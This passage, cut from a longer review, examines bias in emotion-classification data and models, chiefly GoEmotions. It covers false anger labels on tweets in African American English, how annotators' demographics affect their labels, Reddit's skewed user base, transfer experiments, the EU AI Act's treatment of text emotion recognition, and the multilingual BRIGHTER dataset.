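| Model | Other tweets | Dialect-heavy tweets | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 25% | 60% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | about 10% | about 24% | 2.3 |
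| GPT-4o-mini | about 7.5% | about 21% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | about 7% | about 19% | 2.6 |

SpanEmo predicted anger in most of the dialect-heavy tweets that in-group annotators did not consider angry. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes, but they were less evenly distributed.

GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets as in the others, and SpanEmo missed it 1.8 times as often. All the models except SpanEmo falsely detected disgust at least 2.3 times as often in the dialect-heavy tweets. For joy, anger and disgust, the four models' labels typically matched the outsiders' labels more closely than those of the in-group annotators, but for love they were closer to the in-group's.

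The researchers credit Latimer's additional training with reducing bias, but the evidence is weak because a ratio of 2.6 is barely different from 2.8 in a sample of this size.

### How much of the gap is due to dialect?

Tweets with more AAVE features differed from the others in several ways that could affect the false anger rate, most obviously in profanity. Two of the features are profane, so a tweet could count as dialect-heavy partly because it contained a swearword. The comparison therefore doesn't separate dialect from profanity. To do that, the researchers would need to compare dialect-heavy tweets with equally profane tweets in general American English. The cause matters little to a person whose friendly message is flagged, but a developer needs to know it to decide whether to work on swearwords or grammar.

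The dialect-heavy tweets also seem to have been angrier. SpanEmo detected 91% of the angry tweets, 49% of its anger labels were correct, and its overall false anger rate was 37%. If a is the share of tweets that were angry according to the reference labels, then

0.91a / (0.91a + 0.37(1 − a)) = 0.49

which gives a ≈ 0.28, or about 245 of the 875 tweets. For false anger rates of 25% and 60% to average 37%, only about a third of the tweets without anger can have been dialect-heavy. That leaves anger in nearly half of the dialect-heavy tweets and only slightly more than a tenth of the others. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but the difference is large.

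A sample with more angry tweets probably also has more that nearly sound angry, such as joking insults, and a classifier will make more mistakes on those in any dialect. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect harder tweets. The researchers could check this by comparing tweets that annotators rated as equally ambiguous.

The number of annotators may matter too. In one passage, Dorn and colleagues write that an emotion counts as present if a single annotator rates it "strong". If each annotator has a 10% chance of giving a tweet that rating for anger, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one annotator, 19% with two and 27% with three. The dialect-heavy tweets had fewer annotators, so this rule would miss more of the anger in them, and more of the models' anger labels would count as false. Another passage describes using the most common rating, which wouldn't have this effect, so it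 is hard to know how serious the problem is.

The false anger rates also depend on the score at which a prediction counts. SpanEmo and the RoBERTa classifier give each emotion a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above. *roberta-base-go_emotions*, SamLowe's page for a popular RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, gives 0.5 as the usual cutoff and reports that 0.15 gave the best balance for anger. At 0.5, the model detected 38% of the angry comments in the GoEmotions test data, and 65% of its anger labels were correct. At 0.15, it detected 60%, but only 45% of its anger labels were correct. A cutoff of 0.05 would produce even more false anger, so people who use such a model at the usual cutoff should see lower rates than those in the table. The ratio of false anger rates between dialect-heavy and other tweets could be higher or lower.

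These limitations don't invalidate the finding, because in-group annotators agreed fairly well about anger and all four models had much higher false anger rates on dialect-heavy tweets. But the study is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

### Anger by neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also ran several models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. The higher the share of African American residents in a neighbourhood, the more anger the models predicted (a median correlation of 0.27) and the less joy (−0.10). The share of white residents had a stronger, negative correlation with predicted anger (−0.51).

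A correlation of 0.27 means that the share of African American residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. Even an effect of that size could mislead someone who used the predictions to map wellbeing across a city, as some researchers do with tweets. But nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets by hand, so this analysis can't distinguish false anger from real anger. People in poorer neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. The comparison includes two models that had performed poorly on the labelled tweets, but not GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers could afford to run on only 2,500 tweets.

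### Did the Indian annotators cause it?

The GoEmotions labels can't explain the whole pattern, because models built on other data show it too. Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021) trained the original SpanEmo classifier on tweets from SemEval's 2018 competition, and the words it associated most strongly with anger included "pissed", "idiots" and "dammit". GPT-4o-mini wasn't built as a GoEmotions classifier, though the huge range of text it was trained on may have included GoEmotions. Its false anger ratio was still higher than that of the RoBERTa model trained on the Indian annotators' labels.

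SpanEmo's high false anger rates may also come from its training data. For *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) collected many of the tweets by searching for words such as "angry", "mad" and "fury". The tweets were labelled by 303 crowd workers, usually seven to a tweet, and an emotion counted if at least two of them chose it. As a result, 36% of the English tweets have an anger label, compared with about 4% of the comments in the GoEmotions test data. A classifier trained on so many tweets labelled as angry will tend to predict anger often, whoever labelled them.

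In the regressions, the AAVE features together explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger predictions, 26% in out-group annotators' anger ratings, 20% in African American annotators' ratings, and 18% in the predictions of the RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions. By this measure, at least, the GoEmotions model's anger labels depended on dialect and profanity no more than the African American annotators' did.

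Dialect may also be a better way to divide the annotators than nationality. The outsiders in the Los Angeles study were people who don't speak AAVE, a group that includes most Americans. White annotators from Oregon might have misread the same comments in GoEmotions.

A direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would change only the labels. Researchers could ask AAVE speakers, other Americans and Indians to label the same GoEmotions comments, train a copy of one model on each set of labels, and run all three copies on the same tweets. If the copy trained on Indian labels wrongly labelled the most tweets as angry, the annotators would be at least partly responsible. If all three made this mistake about equally often, the cause would more likely be the choice of comments or what the model had learned before training on these labels.

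### Newer models and other varieties of English

Nobody seems to have repeated the Los Angeles study on newer models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was a small, cheap model even then, so the best current models may well do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tests whether language models can identify features of the dialect and continue a conversation in it. Those skills should help a model interpret emotion, but a model could identify habitual "be" correctly and still label a joke as angry.

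Most evidence on other varieties of English comes from related tasks. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports that three classifiers trained to recognise positive and negative Google reviews varied significantly in performance between Australian, Indian and British English. *Far Out* (2026) tests language models on Australian and Indian slang, including "maggot bag", an Australian term for a meat pie that an emotion classifier could easily mistake for disgust. It also cites a 2024 study in which leading language models did worse on Nigerian English, particularly at labelling emotions. That study is the closest parallel to the AAVE results, and it suggests that the problem isn't limited to one dialect or to American racial stereotypes.

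Emotion software can also treat groups differently when dialect is not involved. Mohammad and colleagues tested the competition's entries on sentences written to reveal bias. Most systems consistently gave higher emotion scores to sentences about people of one race or gender, though which group scored higher could vary by emotion.

### Where the software is in use

The best-documented government use is at the US border. 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* uses documents obtained through public records requests to show that Customs and Border Protection bought software from Fivecast that looks for risky phrases and emotions in online posts. Senator Markey's office says the agency used the software, called Onyx, from 2019 to 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* discusses AI tools that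 the department kept using despite finding that they affected people's rights, and reports that it asked for an extension for Onyx.

Such software could draw undeserved attention to people by labelling their friendly posts as angry. But none of these reports describes how Onyx detects emotion, how often it mislabels the emotion in AAVE posts, or a case in which a false anger label harmed a traveller. Onyx may have nothing to do with GoEmotions.

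Social scientists use emotion classifiers too. Dorn and colleagues found 21 papers with "emotion" in the title at four conferences in 2023 and 2024, and three of the papers used SpanEmo. Researchers have also used tweets to study the public's emotional response to the Black Lives Matter movement. False anger could seriously distort such a study, since classifiers are most likely to mislabel tweets by the people it is about.

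The page for SamLowe's model listed 842,421 downloads in one month in 2026. The number of users could be far lower, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. The figure also doesn't show what people did with the model. SamLowe warns on the same page that the GoEmotions data contain visible labelling errors, which probably limit the model's performance.

Evidence that false anger causes harm in moderation, hiring and mental health is limited. Dorn and colleagues name mental health and hiring as high-stakes uses of emotion detection, but they don't document a case in which false anger kept someone from getting a job or affected their treatment. The research on moderation covers toxicity detectors, which misclassify AAVE in a similar way but don't label emotions.

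### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its rules mostly do not cover text. Article 3(39), quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Recital 18 uses the same definition.

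The European Commission's guidelines treat keystrokes and posture, but not written text, as biometric data (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). An employer's software would therefore be an emotion recognition system if it inferred anger from someone's typing rhythm, but not if it inferred anger from the words they typed.

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and classifies other emotion recognition as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A company can't avoid these rules by calling an emotion an attitude. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the guidelines on high-risk systems treat detecting an "angry attitude" the same as detecting an "angry emotion". But neither rule covers a classifier that reads only text,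 such as one trained on GoEmotions.

An emotion classifier can still be high-risk because of its use. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and some kinds of police and border work, so a classifier that helped to rank cover letters would probably qualify. Content moderation isn't on the list.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the place and setting. Developers must check for biases that could lead to discrimination and manage steps such as labelling.

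A hiring tool trained only on GoEmotions would have trouble meeting these requirements, because short Reddit comments aren't representative of cover letters. The rules on annotators are less clear. Article 10 doesn't require them to share a dialect or nationality with the people the system will assess, so a developer could collect suitable texts and still have outsiders label them. But if those labels caused the tool to wrongly detect anger in one group's writing, the developer would have to look for the bias and take appropriate steps to correct it.

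## Gender, age and race of annotators

In the irony data from Reddit and Twitter, annotators seemed to disagree more along lines of age, gender and ethnicity than of nationality, although the comparison was weak because each text had few annotators. Other studies test these traits more directly, mostly with annotators in the United States, so nationality hardly varies. Their results may not apply to India, where region, religion or caste could matter more than the racial categories that American researchers use.

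### Annotators who resemble the writer

The study closest to GoEmotions, by Li and colleagues, used the same list of emotions to compare writers' own labels with those of outside annotators. The writers were Americans from three age groups (18–27, 28–43 and 44–59), two genders and three racial groups (Black, White and Asian). Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three were out-group annotators, who differed from the writer on at least two of those traits. In all, the study used 399 annotators.

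The researchers compared each group's majority vote with the writer's own labels, using F1. This score combines precision (P), the share of the annotators' labels that the writers also chose, with recall (R), the share of the writers' labels that the annotators found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose writers report joy in 30 posts, and annotators mark joy in 10 of those posts and no others. Precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The figures below are macro averages, so every emotion counts equally, however rare.

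| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Sharing the writer's gender, age and race raised annotators' F1 from 0.28 (out-group) to 0.32 (in-group), about 6% of the gap between the out-group score and a perfect one. The difference is probably real, because in-group annotators also did better when the researchers scored each person separately (F1 of 0.30 against 0.28, p = 0.023). In-group annotators found slightly more of the writers' emotions, but the difference in precision was not quite statistically significant.

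Averaged across emotions, in-group annotators missed 71% of what the writers reported, and out-group annotators missed 76%. On at least half of the posts compared, the out-group's majority vote included none of the emotions the writer had chosen. Often this was presumably because no emotion got two of the three votes.

The long list of similar emotions is part of the problem. When the researchers merged the 28 options into seven, F1 rose to 0.47 for in-group annotators and 0.45 for out-group annotators. The gap halved, so some of the in-group's advantage may come from distinguishing emotions such as joy and excitement. But even then, both groups missed about 60% of the writers' emotions.

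The study can't show whether age, gender or race caused the gap, because out-group annotators differed from the writer on at least two traits. The oldest group of writers was also entirely White. More than half of the posts included images, which GoEmotions annotators never saw, so matching annotators to writers could matter more or less for text-only Reddit comments. Many of the posts that annotators misread badly came from Reddit discussions, and the researchers suspect the cause was missing conversational context, which annotators of the writer's age or race would also lack.

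The language models did better than either group of people, but they also missed half of the emotions the writers reported. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. Their combined labels were no more precise than the in-group's, but they covered more emotions. This helped because many writers chose several emotions, and 22% of the posts with any emotion had four or more. An annotator who gives one correct label to a post with four emotions has a recall of 25% for that post. In-group annotators did about as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

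Li and colleagues also told the models each writer's age, gender and race, which changed F1 by a statistically significant but negligible amount. For both people and models, not knowing these traits seems to have been much less of an obstacle than not knowing the other things about the writer that a stranger wouldn't know.

### Who finds a Reddit comment offensive?

Annotators of different backgrounds could also disagree with one another, whatever the writer meant. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, tested this with POPQUORN, a dataset that records its annotators' backgrounds. In one part, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how much each trait shifted ratings of the same comment, holding the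 other traits constant.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02 |
| Black and White annotators | +0.29 |
| Hispanic and White annotators | −0.30 |
| Ages 60–64 and 25–29 | +0.49 |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 |

The differences for gender and education were not statistically significant. The age difference is the largest in the table, but is only half a point on a five-point scale. The paper's age estimates have a variance of about 0.02, so if the ten age groups were equally large and ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, age would roughly account for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

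The paper probably overstates how certain these differences are. Its regression allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. A person who rates everything harshly therefore counts as about 50 separate pieces of evidence. If personal strictness made up a tenth of the remaining variation, the true standard errors would be larger by a factor of

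√(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4

With that correction, people aged 60–64 would still differ significantly from those aged 18–24, but Black annotators would no longer differ significantly from Asian ones.

The estimates for race also depend on few people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) counts 197 White annotators in this part of POPQUORN and 65 others. These small numbers matter for another of Pei and Jurgens' findings, which compares the annotators' ratings with offensiveness scores the comments already had from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that Ruddit's annotators were probably White.

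The lower correlations for Black and Asian annotators could be due to noise, even if all the groups saw the comments alike. Each comment had six or seven ratings from White annotators but only about two from everyone else combined, and an average of one or two ratings is much noisier than an average of six. Agreement among the annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29) gives a rough measure of how reliable a single rating is. On that basis, the correlation for White annotators would fall from 0.66 to about 0.42 if each comment had only one White rating.

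Results for gender can also change with the analysis. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used 1,000 of the 13,036 offensiveness ratings and found that men gave higher average ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58). The original result is more convincing because that analysis used far more of the ratings and accounted for differences between comments. Both papers found that age makes a difference.

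People over 60 gave higher ratings on average, but not on every comment. Mehrotra and colleagues quote an exception: "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Annotators in their late teens and twenties gave it a 5, while most of those over 50 gave it a 1. A modest average difference between age groups can therefore hide larger differences in opposite directions on individual comments.

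### Gender and age in emotion and sentiment labels

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether annotators' gender affects emotion labels. It reanalysed four existing datasets, including one in which annotators had rated the strength of six emotions in 1,000 news headlines. The men more often gave ratings near zero, but the difference between men and women was not statistically significant for any emotion.

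Little can be learned from this null result, because only three men and three women labelled the headlines. The researchers used a permutation test, which checks whether the difference between the men and the women is larger than the differences between other possible groupings of the same people. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even the most extreme grouping would come up by chance one time in ten, so a valid test of this kind could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. One or two unusual annotators could also have created the apparent difference.

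In the same paper's much larger sentiment dataset, 736 men and 744 women rated 14,071 tweets from very negative to very positive. Men chose the moderate ratings (somewhat negative and somewhat positive) more often, while women more often chose neutral or the extremes, a statistically significant difference. However, neither men nor women agreed significantly more with their own gender's typical answers than with the other's. Men and women may use the scale a little differently while largely agreeing on which tweets are positive.

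*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) mainly reports results about software, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that annotators' age affects their labels. Díaz and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers, replaced the word with "young", and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. The tools were 66% more likely to score the "young" version as positive.

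This shows that a tool can pick up an unfavourable view of old age, but it doesn't show whose view it was. The tweet ratings are also poorly suited to comparing young and old annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most common combinations of traits among the people who gave those ratings, and all ten describe people aged 50 to 79.

Ding, You and colleagues (2022) report in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* that the accuracy of software that sorted material into positive and negative could differ by about 4.5% depending on which demographic group's labels they treated as correct. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the software.

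The studies that compare groups of annotators vary greatly in size:

| Study | What people judged | Annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Emotions in 729 posts | 399 | In-group F1 higher by 0.04 |
| Pei and Jurgens | Offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | Differences by age and race, none between men and women |
| Pei and Jurgens | Politeness of 3,718 emails | 506 | Differences by age, race and education, and a very small one by gender |
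| Biester and colleagues | Emotions in 1,000 headlines | 6 | No significant gender difference |
| Biester and colleagues | Sentiment of 14,071 tweets | 1,480 | Men chose moderate ratings more often |
| Biester and colleagues | Similarity of 498 word pairs | 353 | No significant gender difference |
| Biester and colleagues | What 1,200 texts imply | 493 | No significant gender difference |

Gender seems to matter less than age or race, at least for judgments of offensiveness and politeness. Only two rows concern emotions, and one of those is based on six people.

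### Does a group average predict one person's label?

Even where groups differ on average, an annotator's group may be a poor predictor of how that person labels. Assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful group membership is for predicting individual labels.

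The researchers used judgments by 5,002 American annotators of whether 22,360 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels, about 22 per person before some were set aside for testing. They added a component shared by annotators of the same gender, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

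| Annotators | Individual habits only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Ages 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Ages 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

Real demographic groups were no more useful than random ones, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But the basic model already had each annotator's earlier labels. If women were stricter than men, those labels would already reflect it, and adding "woman" would give the model no new information. The experiment shows that demographic traits add little when a model has an annotator's earlier labels, but it did not test whether they help without those labels, and it did not include race.

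In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets, including POPQUORN's set of Reddit comments. Together the datasets had 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

The four traits slightly improved predictions on new texts for annotators the model had been trained on, but each annotator's ID number improved them far more. The traits hardly helped when the annotators were new. The second result matters more to a developer who wants to know how, say, older women would label a dataset that no older women have seen.

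The slight improvement for familiar annotators went mostly to people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. POPQUORN's offensiveness raters include 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his sixties with one. His traits identify him, so the model can learn his personal rating habits from them. The traits brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations, so the improvement had little to do with demographics.

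Pei and Jurgens found that ratings differed by age and race. Their largest age difference was 0.49 points, between annotators aged 60–64 and those aged 25–29. If individual ratings of a comment vary around each group's average with a standard deviation of 1, a person from the older group will rate the comment higher than a person from the younger group about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside. The difference between the groups is clear, but it is a poor basis for guessing how either person will rate the comment. The GoEmotions annotators, who were all Indian, also differed greatly from one another in how many emotions they chose.

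The new-annotator test was also demanding. For the Reddit comments, the model learned from 183 people and had to predict the ratings of 53 others. Some racial groups included so few people that the model could easily have missed a real pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge a conflicting result from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), whose model improved with demographic information and got worse with annotator identifiers.

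In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms, which learn each person's habits from past ratings to predict new ones, did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others. If only a few annotators understand a dialect or a joke, their labels may be among the hardest to predict.

### How a small difference can shift a whole dataset

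A trait that barely helps to predict one person's label can still change many labels in a dataset if nearly all the annotators share it. Individual quirks partly cancel out over thousands of labels, while a shared tendency shifts them all in the same direction.

Take an invented set of 1,000 short replies that end in a full stop. Each annotator under 30 has a 55% chance of reading any one of them as annoyed, and each annotator over 50 has a 45% chance. In a mixed group, someone who knew only an annotator's age could guess that person's label correctly 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. If the two age groups were equally large, age would explain only

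0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01

or 1% of the variation in individual labels. Now suppose that a developer recruits from only one age group and takes a majority vote.

| Annotators | Labelled annoyance, three votes each | Labelled annoyance, 15 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| All under 30 | 575 | about 650 |
| Half under 30, half over 50 | 500 | 500 |
| All over 50 | 425 | about 350 |

With three votes per reply, choosing annotators from one age group over the other changes the total by 150 out of 1,000. More votes per reply make the difference larger, because a group's slight preference becomes more likely to decide the majority.

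The example uses the most sensitive case, in which annotators are almost evenly split on every reply. If 95% of younger annotators and 85% of older ones saw annoyance, the same ten-point difference would change only about 5% of the labels with three votes per reply. A one-sided annotator pool should therefore have fairly little effect on the labels of comments that nearly everyone reads alike. It will have more effect on ambiguous comments, and the low agreement on most GoEmotions emotions suggests that the dataset has many of them.

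To change the total much, the shared tendency also has to be in a consistent direction. If younger people see more annoyance in some comments and less in others, as with the remark about women's studies, the total may hardly change even though many individual labels do. The tendency is likely to be strongest when the text is about the annotators' own group or uses its dialect, as in the tweets in African American Vernacular English. Both papers by Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study in which gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender annotators found homophobic comments more toxic than other people did. Averaging over all kinds of text would make such an effect look smaller.

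A moderate imbalance does much less harm than a complete one. If 65% of the annotators in the example were under 30, about 522 replies would get the annoyance label, only 22 more than with an even mix. Nobody can do this calculation for GoEmotions, because its paper doesn't report the annotators' ages or genders. Chance alone probably didn't make the pool very lopsided. The work was as concentrated as if 44 people had shared it equally, and in a random sample of 44 from a population that is half women, the share of women would usually be between 35% and 65%. But crowdworkers aren't a random sample, and a recruitment method that mostly reached young men could have produced a much stronger imbalance. The only background traits that all GoEmotions annotators are known to share are their country and being native English speakers.

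## Reddit as the only source, and collecting from several

Even a perfect cross-section of annotators would produce a skewed dataset if a narrow group of people had written all the texts. GoEmotions takes every text from Reddit, and most people don't write there.

### Who writes on Reddit

Demszky and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, as evidence that Reddit's users skew young and male. In the survey, 6% of American adults who were online said they used Reddit, compared with 15% of online men aged 18 to 29 and 5% of online women the same age. If about as many young women as young men were online, about three-quarters of Reddit's young American users were men. This estimate is rough because Pew interviewed only 2,252 adults of all ages, by telephone.

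Reddit has grown a lot since then. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of American adults use the site, up from 18% in 2021, although Pew changed its survey methods in 2023 and is cautious about comparisons with earlier years. Men and people under 30 are still more likely to use it. Education makes a difference too. About 40% of college graduates use Reddit, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. If the three groups were equally large, the graduates' share of American users would be

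40 / (40 + 28 + 15) ≈ 0.48

or nearly half. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to use the site. The GoEmotions paper mentions neither education nor politics, though both could affect how people write about a president or a pay rise. Its comments date from 2005 to January 2019, when Reddit's users may have been a narrower group than they are today.

These surveys describe users, and many users only read. GoEmotions contains only what people wrote, so someone who posts 50 comments a day is much more likely to appear in it than someone who posts once a month. Suppose that 75% of users are men and that each man writes twice as many comments as each woman. Men would then write

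(0.75 × 2) / (0.75 × 2 + 0.25) ≈ 0.86

or 86% of the comments. If women wrote more than men, the skew would be smaller than the surveys suggest. Pew also surveys only people in the United States, so its figures don't show how many comments come from India, Britain or anywhere else.

### What one website does to its texts

The same person may write differently on Reddit than in an email or a review. Most members use invented names, so they can describe their depression or insult a stranger without their colleagues finding out. Members vote comments up or down, and popular comments usually appear near the top, which probably encourages quick jokes and opinions that most of the forum's members already share. Each forum also has its own habits, so someone who complains about a divorce may get sympathy in one and puns in another.

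Some of these habits show up in GoEmotions. Demszky and colleagues list the words most typical of each emotion, and in that list "cake" is as strongly associated with excitement as "happy" and "wow" are. This is probably because of "cake day", Reddit's name for the anniversary of a member joining, when other members often congratulate them. The word is a much weaker sign of excitement in a message to a bakery.

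"Dare" is probably among the words most typical of anger in GoEmotions because of the phrase "how dare you", which people online often write in mock outrage, as in the comment "[NAME] is bae, how dare you". The dataset keeps only comments of at least three tokens, so it excludes other habits, such as the single letter "F", a joke from a video game that Reddit users sometimes post in response to a death or a small misfortune.

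Some Reddit users add "/s" to a comment to mark it as sarcastic, a convention that an annotator who has never used the site may not know. *Sarcastic comments on Reddit and Twitter* (2025) used more than 1.2 million comments from the two sites to study how people word the comments they tag as sarcastic. Such tags are useful because they come from the writer, but they miss sarcasm that the writer expected readers to recognize without a tag.

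### Balancing forums doesn't balance people

Alon and Ko describe limiting the number of comments from each subreddit and for each predicted emotion as part of the team's response to this skew. Neither limit uses information about who wrote a comment, so either could reduce or increase the skew.

A hypothetical site has one large forum of 100,000 comments and nine small ones of 10,000 each. A developer keeps at most 10,000 randomly chosen comments from each forum.

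| Who writes in the forums | Comments by men before the limit | Comments by men after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large forum 90% men, small forums 50% men | 71% | 54% |
| Large forum 50% men, small forums 90% men | 69% | 86% |
| All forums 75% men | 75% | 75% |

The developer can't use the number of comments in each forum to tell which row applies, because the small forums on Reddit might be about knitting or about obscure video games.

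Limiting the number of comments for each predicted emotion has a similar problem. Randomly deleting comments with the most common emotions would leave men's share of the dataset unchanged if they wrote 75% of the comments for every emotion. But if women wrote most of the grateful comments and gratitude was common enough to reach the limit, the developer would delete more comments by women than by men.

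The GoEmotions paper doesn't describe a limit on comments per author, either. The dataset averages about 120 comments per subreddit, so a few busy members could account for a noticeable share of a subreddit's comments. Researchers could check this because the released files include usernames. But usernames seldom reveal age or gender, so researchers can't adjust for these traits as Pew does when it weights its survey to match the population.

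### Does GoEmotions generalise?

Demszky and colleagues write in the GoEmotions abstract that the dataset "generalizes well to other domains and different emotion taxonomies". They base this claim on experiments with nine other emotion datasets. Five contain tweets, and the other four contain news headlines, everyday dialogues, people's accounts of their own emotional experiences (ISEAR), and sentences based on a database of word meanings.

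For each of these target datasets, the team trained three versions of BERT, a language model that had already learned from general text:

- The baseline learned emotions only from the target dataset.
- The "frozen" version learned from GoEmotions first. The team then replaced its final layer and trained only that layer on the target dataset.
- The "unfrozen" version also learned from GoEmotions and got a new final layer, but the team then trained the whole model on the target dataset.

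The team trained each version on 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 examples from the target dataset, or on 80% of it, and repeated every experiment on ten random splits. The paper discusses three datasets in detail: ISEAR, a set of tweets and the sentences based on word meanings. With 100 or 200 examples, both versions that had learned from GoEmotions did significantly better than the baseline on all three. The unfrozen version still did better with 500 and 1,000 examples, but with 80% of the dataset it did about as well as the baseline.

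This is useful to a company that has only 200 labelled customer emails, and the paper gives that kind of use as the purpose of the experiments. It is much weaker evidence that people elsewhere would agree with the GoEmotions labels. The reason lies in the final layer. The rest of the model turns a comment into a list of numbers, h, and the final layer turns h into a score for each emotion:

scores = σ(Wh + b)

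Here W has one row of weights per emotion, b adjusts for how common each emotion is, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the annotators had swapped joy and anger on every comment in GoEmotions. Apart from random variation in training, the model would learn the same h, with the rows for joy and anger exchanged in W. The experiments discard W and b and learn new ones from the target dataset, so this model would transfer just as well, even though its training labels for joy and anger were swapped.

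If annotators label friendly swearing as anger, the model may learn an h that hardly distinguishes friendly from hostile swearing, and 200 new examples may not be enough to correct it. This could lower the score on the target dataset, but the baseline starts without any emotion training, so a model trained on flawed GoEmotions labels could still beat it easily. Testing whether the annotators' background mattered would have required a second copy of GoEmotions labelled by other people.

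Someone who downloads a finished GoEmotions classifier and runs it on customer emails doesn't retrain it, so tests without retraining are more relevant to that use. In one such test, the study of tweets from Los Angeles, the classifier's false anger rate was more than twice as high for dialect-heavy tweets as for the others. This is a reason to doubt that the classifier works equally well for everyone. But the study can't separate the effect of Reddit from the effect of the Indian annotators, because its tweets came from a different website and its reference labels came from different people.

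### BRIGHTER: a different source for each language

Collecting text from several sources seems the obvious remedy for relying on Reddit. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) combines nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages from social media, news, speeches, literature and other sources. Fluent speakers of each language labelled six emotions, or neutral if they found none. The researchers used crowdwork sites for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, and recruited annotators directly for the other languages, because the usual sites have few speakers of many of them.

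The project has many sources, but most languages have only one or two. For Algerian Arabic, the researchers translated a French-language novel by Mohammed Dib. For Hindi, they asked annotators to write emotional sentences on topics such as family, and added some generated by ChatGPT. The table lists the sources for six languages and the share of training texts that have more than one emotion or none.

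| Language | Source | Annotators | More than one emotion | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Stories from Reddit and texts from another dataset | 122 | 47% | 14% |
| German | Nine Reddit forums | 10 | 34% | 24% |
| Latin American Spanish | YouTube comments | 12 | 39% | 0% |
| Hindi | Sentences written for the dataset | 5 | 11% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | Twitter | 106 | 2% | 53% |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News headlines | 3 | 0.4% | 48% |

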